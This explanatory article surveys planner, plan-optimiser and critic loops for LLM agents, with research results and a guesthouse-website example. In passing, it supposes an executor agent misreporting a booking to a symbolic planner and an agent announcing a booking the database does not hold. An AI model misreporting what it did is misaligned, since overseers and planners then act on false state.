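# Planner, plan-optimiser and critic loops for LLM agents: how they work, when they help and how they fail

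## What planners, optimisers and critics do for an agent

A large language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Agents write software, search the web and operate other programs, sometimes for hours. For long jobs, developers often divide the work among several roles. A planner writes a plan, a plan-optimiser improves it, other roles carry it out, and a critic judges the result and may send it back.

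### The agent and its loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the inner loop of Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model either replies with a final message, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call. A tool call is a structured instruction to do something outside the model, such as listing the files in a folder or running a test. The program performs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

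Every round lengthens the prompt, so a long job eventually reaches the limit of the context window, which is the number of tokens (word fragments) a model can take into account at once. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. Codex then continues from the shorter version, which can lose details.

The harness is the software around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tools, stores state and enforces limits. The trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, actions and results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both terms similarly and notes that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. It also distinguishes the trace from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its run by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the airline's database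 holds the reservation.

### The roles, with a guesthouse as the example

Suppose the owner of a six-room guesthouse asks a team of agents for a booking website. The job has four parts: a data model (the tables that record rooms, guests and stays), a booking page for choosing dates, a payment page, and tests. The parts are connected. Both pages read and write the data model, the payment page needs a booking to charge for, and the tests have to check, among other things, that two parties cannot book the same room for the same night.

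The planner turns this goal into steps and may revise them later. Here it would probably put the data model first, then the two pages, with tests alongside each. How much a planner should settle in advance is a design choice. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) prompts the model with "You are a PLANNER, not an implementer" and requires a plan that leaves the executor no judgement calls. By contrast, the planner in a web application harness that Anthropic described in March 2026 expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification but avoids fine technical detail, because a wrong detail would carry through into all the later work.

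A plan optimiser, which papers also call a refiner, edits an existing plan, usually in response to criticism. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with simulated household robots. Asked to microwave a plate with an egg on it, the planner wrote a sequence that put the plate into the microwave while the door was still closed. The critic pointed this out, and the planner added steps to open and close the door. The planner also acted as the optimiser here, which is common. For the guesthouse, a critic might notice that no step decides how long an unpaid booking holds a room, and the optimiser would insert one before the payment page.

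Executors, also called actors, workers or generators, carry out the steps by acting on the environment. They need little context. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an executor receives only its own instructions and the output of the steps it depends on, not the overall task, so a smaller and cheaper model can fill the role. An executor working on the payment page would get the table definitions but not the owner's original request.

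The critic, also called an evaluator or judge, assesses a plan or result and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the critic is prompted to return a written critique and the word APPROVE or REJECT. The program uses the verdict to decide what to do next, and the optimiser or executor uses the critique to make improvements. A critic can also test running software, as the one in Anthropic's harness does by clicking through the application as a user would. It fails a piece of work if the score on any of several criteria is below the threshold for that criterion.

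A loop needs an orchestrator to assign the work and decide what happens next. The orchestrator can be a short ordinary program or an LLM agent. For example, *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a "leader", which settles conflicts between the other agents, among the generic roles of agent teams.

### The general loop

Put together, the roles give a loop like this one:

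```
plan = planner(goal)
repeat at most R times:
    verdict, reasons = critic(goal, plan)
    if verdict is "approve": leave this inner loop
    plan = optimiser(plan, reasons)

while plan has unfinished steps and budget remains:
    step = next unfinished step
    result = executor(step)
    verdict, reasons = critic(step, result)
    if verdict is "continue": mark step as finished
    if verdict is "replan":   plan = optimiser(plan, reasons)
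    if verdict is "stop":     return result, reasons
return the work, with a list of any unfinished steps
```

R limits the rounds of criticism of the plan, and the budget limits the time, tokens or money spent on the whole run. If the critic still objects after R rounds, this version of the loop carries out the plan anyway, though another version might ask a person. A language model, an ordinary test suite or both can check the result of each step. After a replan, the step is still unfinished, so the executor either tries it again or carries out the step that replaced it in the new plan.

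The parts of the loop appeared separately, mostly between 2022 and 2024. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model mix written thoughts with actions and observations, so that it could adjust its plan as results came in. This beat specially trained agents by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, but on a question-answering task the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed the gains to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks. Two papers added criticism in March 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model draft an answer, comment on the draft and revise it, for up to four rounds. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used an actor, an evaluator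 that scored each attempt, and a third model that turned a failure into a written lesson for the next attempt. With those lessons in memory, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. Two months later, *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) made planning a separate stage by telling a model to divide a reasoning problem into subtasks and then carry them out, but left refinement of the plan to future work. MetaGPT and ChatDev then combined such parts in teams of agents with the job roles of a software company.

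These roles don't require separate models. *LLM-Cave* (2025), a benchmark built on a small cave-exploration game, pairs a planner with a critic that can be the same LLM with a different prompt or another LLM, and its experiments use the same one. Madaan and colleagues ran everything on one model with three prompts. In Codex, planning is a tool that the agent's model calls to change its list of steps. The main argument for splitting the roles is that it gives each model less to handle. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Plan-and-Act* that a single model tends to lose track of the goal when it must both hold the strategy and work out every click. They trained a planner and an executor separately for web tasks, and their planner rewrites the plan after every step, not only after errors. Whether splitting the roles is worthwhile depends on the task and the model.

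"Critic" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. There, a critic is a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state or action. Training uses this estimate to adjust the system's behaviour. The critic in an LLM loop gives written feedback and a verdict during the task, without changing the model's weights. Jia and colleagues' system has both an LLM critic, which flags the closed microwave door, and a learned value function, which helps train the policies that move the robots.

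### Why long tasks invite such loops

The main argument for using planners, optimisers and critics is that small error rates compound over long jobs. If a job needs N steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job, then the job succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a ten-step job succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step job 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) inverts the formula to show that success falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% per step, success falls to 50% at 69 steps.

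If a check after every step catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and 100 steps succeed 82% of the time (0.998^100). The task length with a 50% chance of success rises to roughly 350 steps. Small improvements per step therefore make much longer tasks feasible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same reasoning, cutting a task into the smallest possible pieces to lower the error rate of each one.

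The 82% figure assumes that errors are independent, that every error the check catches can be repaired, and that the check itself does no harm. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the check also spoils 1% of the sound steps by insisting on needless changes, and these are never fixed. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time and the whole job 30% of the time, which is worse than having no check. With errors this rare, a critic that spoils more than about 0.8% of sound steps makes the job less likely to succeed, and LLM critics do misjudge sound work. Some errors also can't be repaired. If the guesthouse agents test the payment page with a real card, or email a confirmation to a real guest, revising the code later won't undo it.

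Experiments count against the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The models had to look up the numbers assigned to words in a supplied dictionary and keep a running total. Nearly all of them got the first step right. Yet the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had made at least one error by the fifteenth turn in more than half its runs. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the conversation history. The more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. If earlier errors make later ones more likely in this way, fixing an error early helps more than the simple formula predicts. However, models that reason at length before answering largely escaped the effect, so it may matter less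 for agents built on them.

On more varied tasks, measured success rates fall both above and below the formula's predictions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models and reports that reliability decays faster than it would if errors were independent. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. But the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the formula predicts only about a third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, also finds results on both sides of the formula's curve. The figures of 37% and 82% therefore illustrate why checks could matter but are not reliable forecasts for any particular agent.

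A slightly richer model lets an error persist for a while before it makes the run fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with made-up rates. A clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run that carries an error also has a 25% chance per step of detecting and clearing it, about 60% survive. Recovery accounts for most of the survival in this example, and a critic can raise the recovery rate only if somebody acts on what it finds.

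That condition often isn't met in practice. Wang and colleagues also had an LLM annotate the traces of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and in 72% of the runs the trace contained evidence of the fault before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. In the guesthouse example, the data model might count the day of departure as an occupied night. Nothing breaks when the executor writes it, but the booking page then rejects bookings for available rooms, the payment page charges for one night too many, and a test based on the same misreading passes.

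## The planner: cutting a long task into steps

Every later step rests on the plan, so a planner's mistakes can be the most expensive ones in a run.

### What a planner reads and writes

A planner reads the goal and usually a description of the current situation, such as the text of a web page. To revise a plan, it also needs a record of what has happened so far. In Plan-and-Act, Erdogan and colleagues give the planner the current page, its earlier plans and the actions already taken.

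The planner also needs to know which tools the executors have. "Charge the guest's card" is a usable step only if some executor can reach a payment service. The prompt can list a handful of tools, but listing a large library takes up much of the context window and makes the right tool harder to find. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups tools by function into a hierarchy of capabilities, so that the planner can split a task into steps the tools can carry out. The paper reports success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than those of the methods it compares against.

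The simplest plan is an ordered list, which *OneDayAgent* (2026) uses for everyday requests. Each item is a bounded subtask that ends with a short answer, and the harness keeps the original request as the overall goal so that the executor doesn't drift from it. A dependency graph also records which steps need the results of others, so it shows which steps can run at the same time.

A subgoal tree splits the goal into subgoals, which may split again, and adds rules for combining them. The trees in *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally* (Kumar, Khatri and Karande, 2026) use three rules. A sequence stops at the first failure, a fallback tries alternatives until one works, and a "parallel" node runs all its subgoals one after another, even if some fail. On 100 ALFWorld household tasks with a small Llama model, the tree alone raised success only from 19% to 24%. Searching through possible action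 sequences before committing to one gave 28% without the tree and 65% with it. The tree was therefore most useful for keeping each search short. This kind of search needs somewhere to try out actions harmlessly, which is possible in a text game but generally not on a live booking site.

A planner can write steps in plain language or in a formal language such as the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its effects and the preconditions that must hold before it. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had gpt-5-nano write plans both ways for 104 tasks on live websites and compared them with human-written plans. In the plain-language plans, 29.4% of the steps matched nothing in the human plan, compared with 15.4% in the PDDL plans. An LLM did the matching, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

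### The guesthouse plan as a graph

For the guesthouse website, a planner might write this graph:

```
A  data model                        needs nothing
B  rule for unpaid bookings          needs nothing
C  booking page                      needs A
D  tests for double bookings         needs A
E  payment page                      needs A, B, C
F  run all tests on the whole site   needs C, D, E
```

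A and B can run in parallel, and so can C and D once A is finished. If every step takes equally long, the job takes four rounds instead of six. Extra executors can't shorten it further because A, C, E and F have to run one after another.

A different plan could have the executor of the payment page work with a made-up booking. E would then need only A and B and could run alongside C and D. The job would take three rounds, but any mismatch between the two pages would not be discovered until F.

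*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) describes how a system can assign steps from such a graph. A supervisor model picks the steps whose prerequisites are complete and gives each one its own instructions and the results it depends on. A planner then writes a smaller plan for that step, and an executor carries it out. After every action, the supervisor marks the step as complete, failed or in need of more work. If there is a problem with the booking page, the system makes a new plan for that page only and leaves the double-booking tests as they are. After each batch of steps, the system checks whether the results still fit the graph and adds, removes or rewrites unfinished steps if they don't.

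This design used up to 82% fewer tokens than the methods it was compared with. The improvement in quality was less clear. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it scored 56.17 on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, compared with 45.38 for Plan-and-Act and 58.26 for plain ReAct. On the travel-planning benchmark, no method met all the constraints in more than 2.5% of cases.

### When to replan

A plan fixed at the start takes little compute, and everyone can work from the same version, but it can't include facts that nobody knows yet. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a request to follow the top contributor to a software project. The first plan can only include a step such as "identify the top contributor and follow them", which leaves the analysis to the executor. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, a revised plan can include the name. Replanning after every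 action raised their success rate by about ten percentage points, but they concede that it is slow and suggest letting the executor decide when to replan.

Many systems replan only when something fails. In the web agent that Aghzal and colleagues tested, an LLM checks after each subgoal whether the page shows the intended result. If repeated attempts fail, the planner decides whether to continue the old plan from the last subgoal that worked or write a new one. One round of replanning improved success substantially, even though the new plans were less similar to the human ones. The share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, though some of those steps may already have been finished.

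Replanning more often isn't always better. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had an untrained Llama model plan at fixed intervals in two games, one a search through a partly hidden graph and the other a simplified Minecraft. Planning before every action and never planning both did worse than an interval in between. They argue that an agent should replan only when the expected gain exceeds the cost in tokens, delay and instability. They model the instability cost as

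k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. An agent with poor plans that keeps changing them will go back and forth between subgoals. The formula suggests why replanning at every step worked for Plan-and-Act, whose planner had specific training for it, and not for the untrained model. Websites also reveal something new after most clicks, so the old plan loses value quickly.

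Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model to choose when to plan, with a penalty for the tokens each plan used. It learned faster than a similarly trained model that never planned. It could also follow plans written by people, and with these it collected diamonds, which it couldn't do alone.

Delay matters more for robots because their surroundings keep changing while the planner runs. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that replanning slows down over a run, since each request carries a longer history of observations and failures. Its controller decides at each possible replanning point whether to replan, and sets a token budget and a time limit for each call. An agent can also abandon the task. In the model of *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), the value of repairing a plan falls steadily as the disruption grows. If a new plan would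 be worth less than stopping, the agent should keep repairing the old one only while repair is worth more than stopping.

### Training a planner

An untrained planner can lower a trained executor's success rate. Erdogan and colleagues tested agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. A trained executor completed 36.97% of the tasks without a planner, but a trained executor using plans from an untrained Llama planner completed only 23.63%, apparently because the plans didn't suit the websites.

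Recordings of web tasks contain clicks but no plans, so there was little data for training a planner. To create some, Erdogan and colleagues had an agent attempt newly generated tasks, kept the runs that a scoring model judged successful, and asked an LLM to write a plan that matched each run. The LLM also had to link every step of the plan to actual clicks, which kept the plans realistic. GPT-4o then generated 10,000 similar pairs of tasks and plans, and later another 5,000 resembling the tasks on which the system still failed. The table gives the share of tasks completed as they added each part.

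| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 23.63% |
| Trained on the benchmark's own 1,113 examples | 22.42% | 20.60% |
| + plans from new successful runs | 24.24% | 30.30% |
| + 10,000 generated plans | 27.10% | 39.40% |
| + 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.63% | 43.63% |
| + replanning after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |
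| + written reasoning in both roles | not tested | 57.58% |

The planner began to help the trained executor only after the 10,000 generated plans were added. The final score of 57.58% beat the previous best of 49.1%, but the executor without a planner was never given the written reasoning, so the gain from the last step can't be attributed to planning. On WebVoyager, which uses real websites, a version built on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.36%, compared with 73.1% for the best earlier text-only system.

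EAGLET, the planner in Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, writes one plan at the start and never revises it. Its training uses two executors built on the same small Llama model, a novice and an expert with extra training on the tasks. Both attempt each task with and without the plan. In the first stage, the researchers discarded any example plan that made either executor do worse. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the planner for the improvement it brought. For each executor that does better with the plan than without it, the planner earns

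(1 + α)^(n − m)

where n is the number of actions without the plan, m is the number with it, and α is 0.2. A plan that turns a failure in 12 actions into a success in 9 earns 1.2³, or about 1.73. A plan earns nothing from an executor that would have completed the task anyway, so the planner gets no credit for the expert's own ability.

Si and colleagues tested the EAGLET planner on ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and a simulated web shop. With its plans, the average score rose from 39.5 to 59.4 for the small Llama executor, from 75.5 to 82.2 for GPT-4.1, and from 84.5 to 88.1 for GPT-5. An earlier trained planner, MPO, raised GPT-5's score only to 85.1. On the ALFWorld tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 with no plan, 79.5 with its own plans and 84.0 with EAGLET's. Training the planner with a simple task-completion reward instead gave 81.5, so the more elaborate reward accounts for 2.5 points of the 8.5-point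 gain over no plan.

In *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide computing power among the three parts of a web agent they built: a planner, an actor and a memory manager that retrieves useful examples from past runs. They enlarged one model at a time and fitted a line relating success to the logarithm of model size. The slope was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Enlarging all three together gave a slope of 15.6, less than for the planner alone, which suggests that the fits are rough. They also had to guess the size of GPT-4o. The evidence that the memory manager needs the least capacity is stronger than the evidence that the planner needs much more than the actor.

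Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train only the planner, with another model grading each complete run. The table shows average success on three sets of web tasks.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 7.9% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| One model, trained | 21.1% | 26.1% | 30.3% |
| Three roles, untrained | 12.4% | 27.4% | 35.2% |
| Three roles, planner trained | 24.0% | 35.1% | 35.8% |

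The paper emphasises the rise from 27.4% to 35.1%, but the newer Qwen3 model gained only 0.6 points from the same training. The fairest comparison for the bottom row is the single model with the same training. The team beat that model by 2.9 to 9.0 points, but made three model calls per step instead of one. Training the planner worked better than training the actor. On four websites, the average was about 48% with a trained planner, 40% with a trained actor and 41% with both trained.

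These percentages no longer reflect what web agents can do. Most come from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, and Wu and colleagues noted that fully equipped agents such as OpenAI's Operator scored far higher than the bare models in their tables. The comparisons between set-ups are still informative, and they suggest that a separately trained planner adds fewer points to a stronger model, though this is partly because a stronger model has less room to improve. EAGLET closed about a third of the small Llama model's gap to a perfect score and still closed almost a quarter of GPT-5's.

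An agent can also fail with a good plan. When Aghzal and colleagues gave gpt-5-nano the human-written plans, it completed only 36.4% of the tasks, and two other small models did worse. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. Agents like these would probably benefit more from carrying out actions better than from having better plans.

### How finely to cut

Smaller steps are easier to carry out and to check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that took this to the extreme by using a separate model call for each move in the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move.

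Several calls voted on every move, and an answer won once it was k votes ahead of any other. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing s moves without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. MAKER used the small model gpt-4.1-mini, whose error rate was below 1%, and solved the puzzle with a lead of three. If each call had handled several moves, the cost would have grown exponentially with the number of moves per call, because votes would have counted as agreeing only if their whole sequences matched.

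The method depended on knowing the subtasks in advance. The researchers had already defined a step as one move and put a correct strategy in every prompt, so no planner had to discover either. Voting also requires every call to answer the same question in a form a program can compare. Two executors could write payment pages for the guesthouse that differ but both work, so counting identical answers would be useless. The researchers say that how to find good decompositions automatically is an open question. In an early trial on multiplying large numbers, they had agents propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals.

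Even with known subtasks, voting fails if the model is usually wrong about one of them. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and gave the model the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but from n = 12 it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. In that case more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, and a call given only the current position can't repair an earlier mistake. One-move steps failed beyond n = 11. The puzzle takes only 168 moves at n = 12, whereas the method had previously handled a million.

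Their remedy is to have the model look further ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model works out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes on the move where these sequences overlap. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can notice. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13.

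Planners tend to split ordinary tasks into too many steps. In the web experiments of Aghzal and colleagues, people used 3.04 subgoals per task on average, while gpt-5-nano used 5.51 in plain language and 4.39 in PDDL. About 70% of the subgoals that the executor could not carry out became feasible once split, but splitting compact subgoals could make them harder. These results favour splitting a subgoal only after the executor has failed at it, as the earlier system ADaPT does.

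### A symbolic planner that calls LLM agents

A symbolic planner is a conventional program that takes a formal description of the possible actions, often in PDDL, and searches for a sequence that leads from the starting state to the goal. The plan is correct if the description is correct. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues propose using such a program to direct LLM agents, where each action in the plan represents a call to one agent.

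The argument for dividing the work between a symbolic planner and LLM agents is that symbolic planners handle long plans well, while LLMs are still unreliable at them. But a symbolic planner would need an enormous description to cover every flight, airline and departure time. An LLM agent can look up the flights when the time comes and choose one that suits the rest of the plan. Using an agent also takes little programming, since the same one can book flights, hotels and taxis from different written instructions. An agent could even suggest additions to the planner's formal description when it finds that something important is missing.

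In the travel-booking demonstration, the symbolic planner plans the sequence of bookings and an agent makes them one at a time. If the agent fails to make a booking, it tries again. If it books a different hotel from the one in the plan, perhaps because of the budget, another agent records the change in the formal description and the planner replans the remaining bookings. If the times clash, as when a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in, the system removes the latest booking and replans.

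The main objection is that the planner's guarantee covers only the formal description. The planner relies on LLM agents to report what has happened, so if an agent misreports a booking, the planner works from a false starting point. The demonstration also doesn't handle cases where nothing fits the remaining budget. Daneshi and colleagues present it only as evidence of feasibility and report no success rates. The approach looks most promising for tasks like travel booking, where the possible actions are few and familiar.

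### How plans go wrong

Some plans include impossible steps, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or clicking a button that the website lacks. Checking each step against the list of tools catches a missing tool before work starts, but the executor may not discover that a button is missing until it reaches the page.

A missing dependency is harder to notice, because every step looks reasonable on its own. The guesthouse graph has one. A and B run at the same time, but if the rule is that an unpaid booking lapses after 20 minutes, the data model needs a column for when each booking was made. The executor building the data model doesn't have the rule and may well leave the column out. Making A wait for B would avoid the problem but add a round. Alternatively, a check of the graph after the first round could add a step to change the tables before later steps use them.

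A plan can also go stale because circumstances change. If the owner switches to another payment provider during work on the booking page, no step has failed, so a system that replans only after failures will still build the payment page for the old provider. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes a more direct trigger for replanning, designed for agents that move through changing and hazardous surroundings. The system saves a snapshot of the situation when it makes a plan. It then computes a staleness score from the time elapsed, the agent's own movement, and changes in objects and hazards, and discards the plan when the score reaches a set threshold. A similar score for the guesthouse could track changes to the owner's instructions, the table definitions and the payment provider's documentation. The threshold would need to be high enough that the agents don't replan after every trivial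 edit, but low enough that they stop building for a provider the owner has dropped.

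## The plan optimiser: revising a plan before and during the work

A plan optimiser is supposed to change the faulty part of a plan and leave the rest alone. When a plan omits a dependency or becomes out of date, most of it is usually still right, and writing a new plan might lose the correct parts and waste finished work. The optimiser can fail by changing too much, or by rewording the plan without fixing the fault.

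### Why editing can be a separate role

In many systems the planner also edits, like the household-robot planner that added steps to open the microwave door. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) argues against this, reasoning that a model that writes, judges and repairs its own plan brings the same biases to all three jobs and so overlooks its own errors. Yet the paper's main system uses one small model, Qwen3-8B, in all three roles, so any bias in the model itself remains. The roles differ in their prompts, the information they receive and their temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is. The model drafts plans at 0.6, judges them at 0.1 and edits them at 0.2.

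A separate optimiser can also correct the mistakes of a critic that sees only part of the plan. In *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026), the critic sees one step and the steps it depends on, while the optimiser sees the whole plan and the user's question. In one trace, the critic flagged a step for not also using a second tool. The optimiser left the plan unchanged because another step already used that tool.

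### Tagging faults and storing versions

Nathan and colleagues plan data analysis for call centres. A typical request is to compare quality scores across unresolved calls in which the customer's mood improved. One tool queries a database, another searches call transcripts, and an LLM combines the results. Each step in a plan names a tool, gives it an instruction and lists the earlier steps it depends on.

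The critic, called a step-wise evaluator, starts with the first step and tags any faults, giving reasons. The tags cover a wrong tool, a faulty instruction, an instruction too complex for one call, a detail repeated from an earlier step, and a task that a second tool could also do. A sound step gets the tag "no change". If there is a fault, the optimiser fixes that step and then repairs whatever the fix has broken elsewhere, such as step numbers and dependencies. It is prompted to make no other improvements, not even to correct the same fault in a later step. The evaluator then moves to the next step, or checks the same position again if the number of steps has changed. The loop ends after a full pass without changes, or after four passes.

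The program stores each version that differs from the last, and the paper calls this series a lineage. For the request above, the first version put everything into one database query, although the database doesn't record changes of mood within a call. The second used the transcript search to find those changes. The third added a step to extract call numbers from the search results, and the fourth added the final comparison. A lineage shows which edit fixed which fault, but it was less useful as an example for the planner. With lineages added to the planner's prompt, six of 14 models produced more plans in the top two rating bands, five produced fewer and three showed no change.

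The loop edits the plan's text without running any tools. This makes it practical for hundreds of requests, but it can't detect when a database query fails or returns nothing. It also accepts every edit without checking that the new version is better, so the latest version may be worse than an earlier one.

The researchers tested the loop on 500 draft plans from Nova-Lite, a small model, with GPT-4o as both evaluator and optimiser. Another LLM rated each plan by how closely it matched a plan that people had checked.

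| Rating | Before the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Very good | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Good | 20.8% | 16.8% |
| Acceptable | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Bad | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Very bad | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Extremely bad | 5.6% | 4.6% |

The share of plans that were good or better rose from 34.4% to 39.6%, but about half were still bad or worse. Among the 269 simple requests, the number of extremely bad plans rose from 8 to 13, so the loop made at least five plans worse.

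False alarms probably explain some of the damage. In a validation set of 400 steps, the evaluator found fault with 15 of the 66 steps that human annotators considered sound. The optimiser made mistakes too. In 160 comparisons with human edits, about a quarter of its plans were rated below "good".

### Ranking several plans before editing

Fan and colleagues use plans to guide an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. The executor is a separate agent that learns moves by reinforcement learning. Before training starts, an LLM reads a paper about the game and some of its code and extracts a graph of subgoals and their prerequisites. A stone pickaxe, for example, requires wood, stone and a table.

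The planner, which this paper calls the actor, writes three candidate plans of three subgoals each. The critic checks every subgoal against the graph and the player's situation, comments on each plan and ranks the three. It also sets a flag for whether the top plan needs changes. If the flag is "no", the program uses the top plan unchanged. If it is "yes", the refiner receives all three plans with the comments and writes the final one, which may combine parts of several.

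In one example, the top plan was to collect iron and then make an iron pickaxe and an iron sword. The critic pointed out that the player had no wood and no furnace, so it could make neither tool. The refiner dropped both tools from the plan and told the player to defeat a skeleton, place a furnace and collect the iron.

The system also revises its plan during the game, making a new one every 100 moves, or sooner if the agent completes all three subgoals. It records how often the agent achieves each planned subgoal and gives these success rates to the LLMs, so they can favour subgoals the agent can already achieve. The contact-centre loop lacks this information because it never runs its plans.

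### Over-refinement

Over-refinement means making a sound plan worse by revising it. Fan and colleagues observed it when they removed the flag, so that the refiner ran every time. In one case, the player had wood and a wooden pickaxe, and stone was in view. The critic found nothing wrong with the top plan, which was to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe. The second-ranked plan had a furnace instead of the table, and the critic had noted that the pickaxe would be impossible without a table. The refiner praised the first plan for meeting all the prerequisites, then returned the second plan word for word. In another case, the plan included a wooden sword that the player could make, but the refiner replaced it with a furnace, for which there might not be enough stone.

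The refiner's published prompt already includes an instruction to keep the top plan if it needs no changes. The flag is a stronger safeguard because the program doesn't call the refiner when the answer is "no".

The researchers removed other parts of the system and compared the results after one million training steps. The score is a kind of average of the success rates on the 22 achievements, and the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation.

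| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 17.6 ± 1.2 |
| No flag, so the refiner always runs | 16.7 ± 1.1 |
| Planner only | 15.4 ± 1.4 |
| Planner and critic, no refiner | 15.3 ± 1.5 |
| Random choice among the planner's candidates | 14.0 ± 1.4 |
| Planner and refiner, no critic | 13.9 ± 1.3 |
| All three roles, no knowledge of the game | 13.1 ± 1.8 |

The flag raised the score by 0.9 points, which is less than one standard deviation. The cases are good evidence that over-refinement happens, but the scores are weak evidence that the flag improves results overall. The critic made a larger difference. A refiner without a critic scored about the same as a random choice and lower than the planner alone. A critic without a refiner didn't improve the score either. Knowledge of the game mattered most, since all three roles together scored lower without it than a single planner did with it.

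The flag can also block an edit that the plan needs. In an example the paper presents as accurate planning, the critic identified that the top plan required a table the player hadn't placed yet. The critic still set the flag to "no", and the plan went ahead without the table.

### Passing internal states instead of text

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver to answer questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each role runs once, in that order. The critic gives feedback but no verdict, so the refiner always runs. Only the solver writes text in their system, LatentMAS, whereas in the ordinary version each agent writes text for the next one to read.

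A language model normally turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), processes it through many layers, and uses the final vector to choose the next token. LatentMAS skips the choice of a token and feeds the final vector back in as the next input, for up to 80 steps. Final vectors don't look like normal inputs, so the system first converts each one with a fixed matrix:

e = hWₐ, with Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

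Here h is the final vector and e is the new input. W_in turns tokens into input vectors, W_out turns final vectors into scores for possible next tokens, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which undoes W_out as nearly as possible. The system computes the matrix once and needs no extra training.

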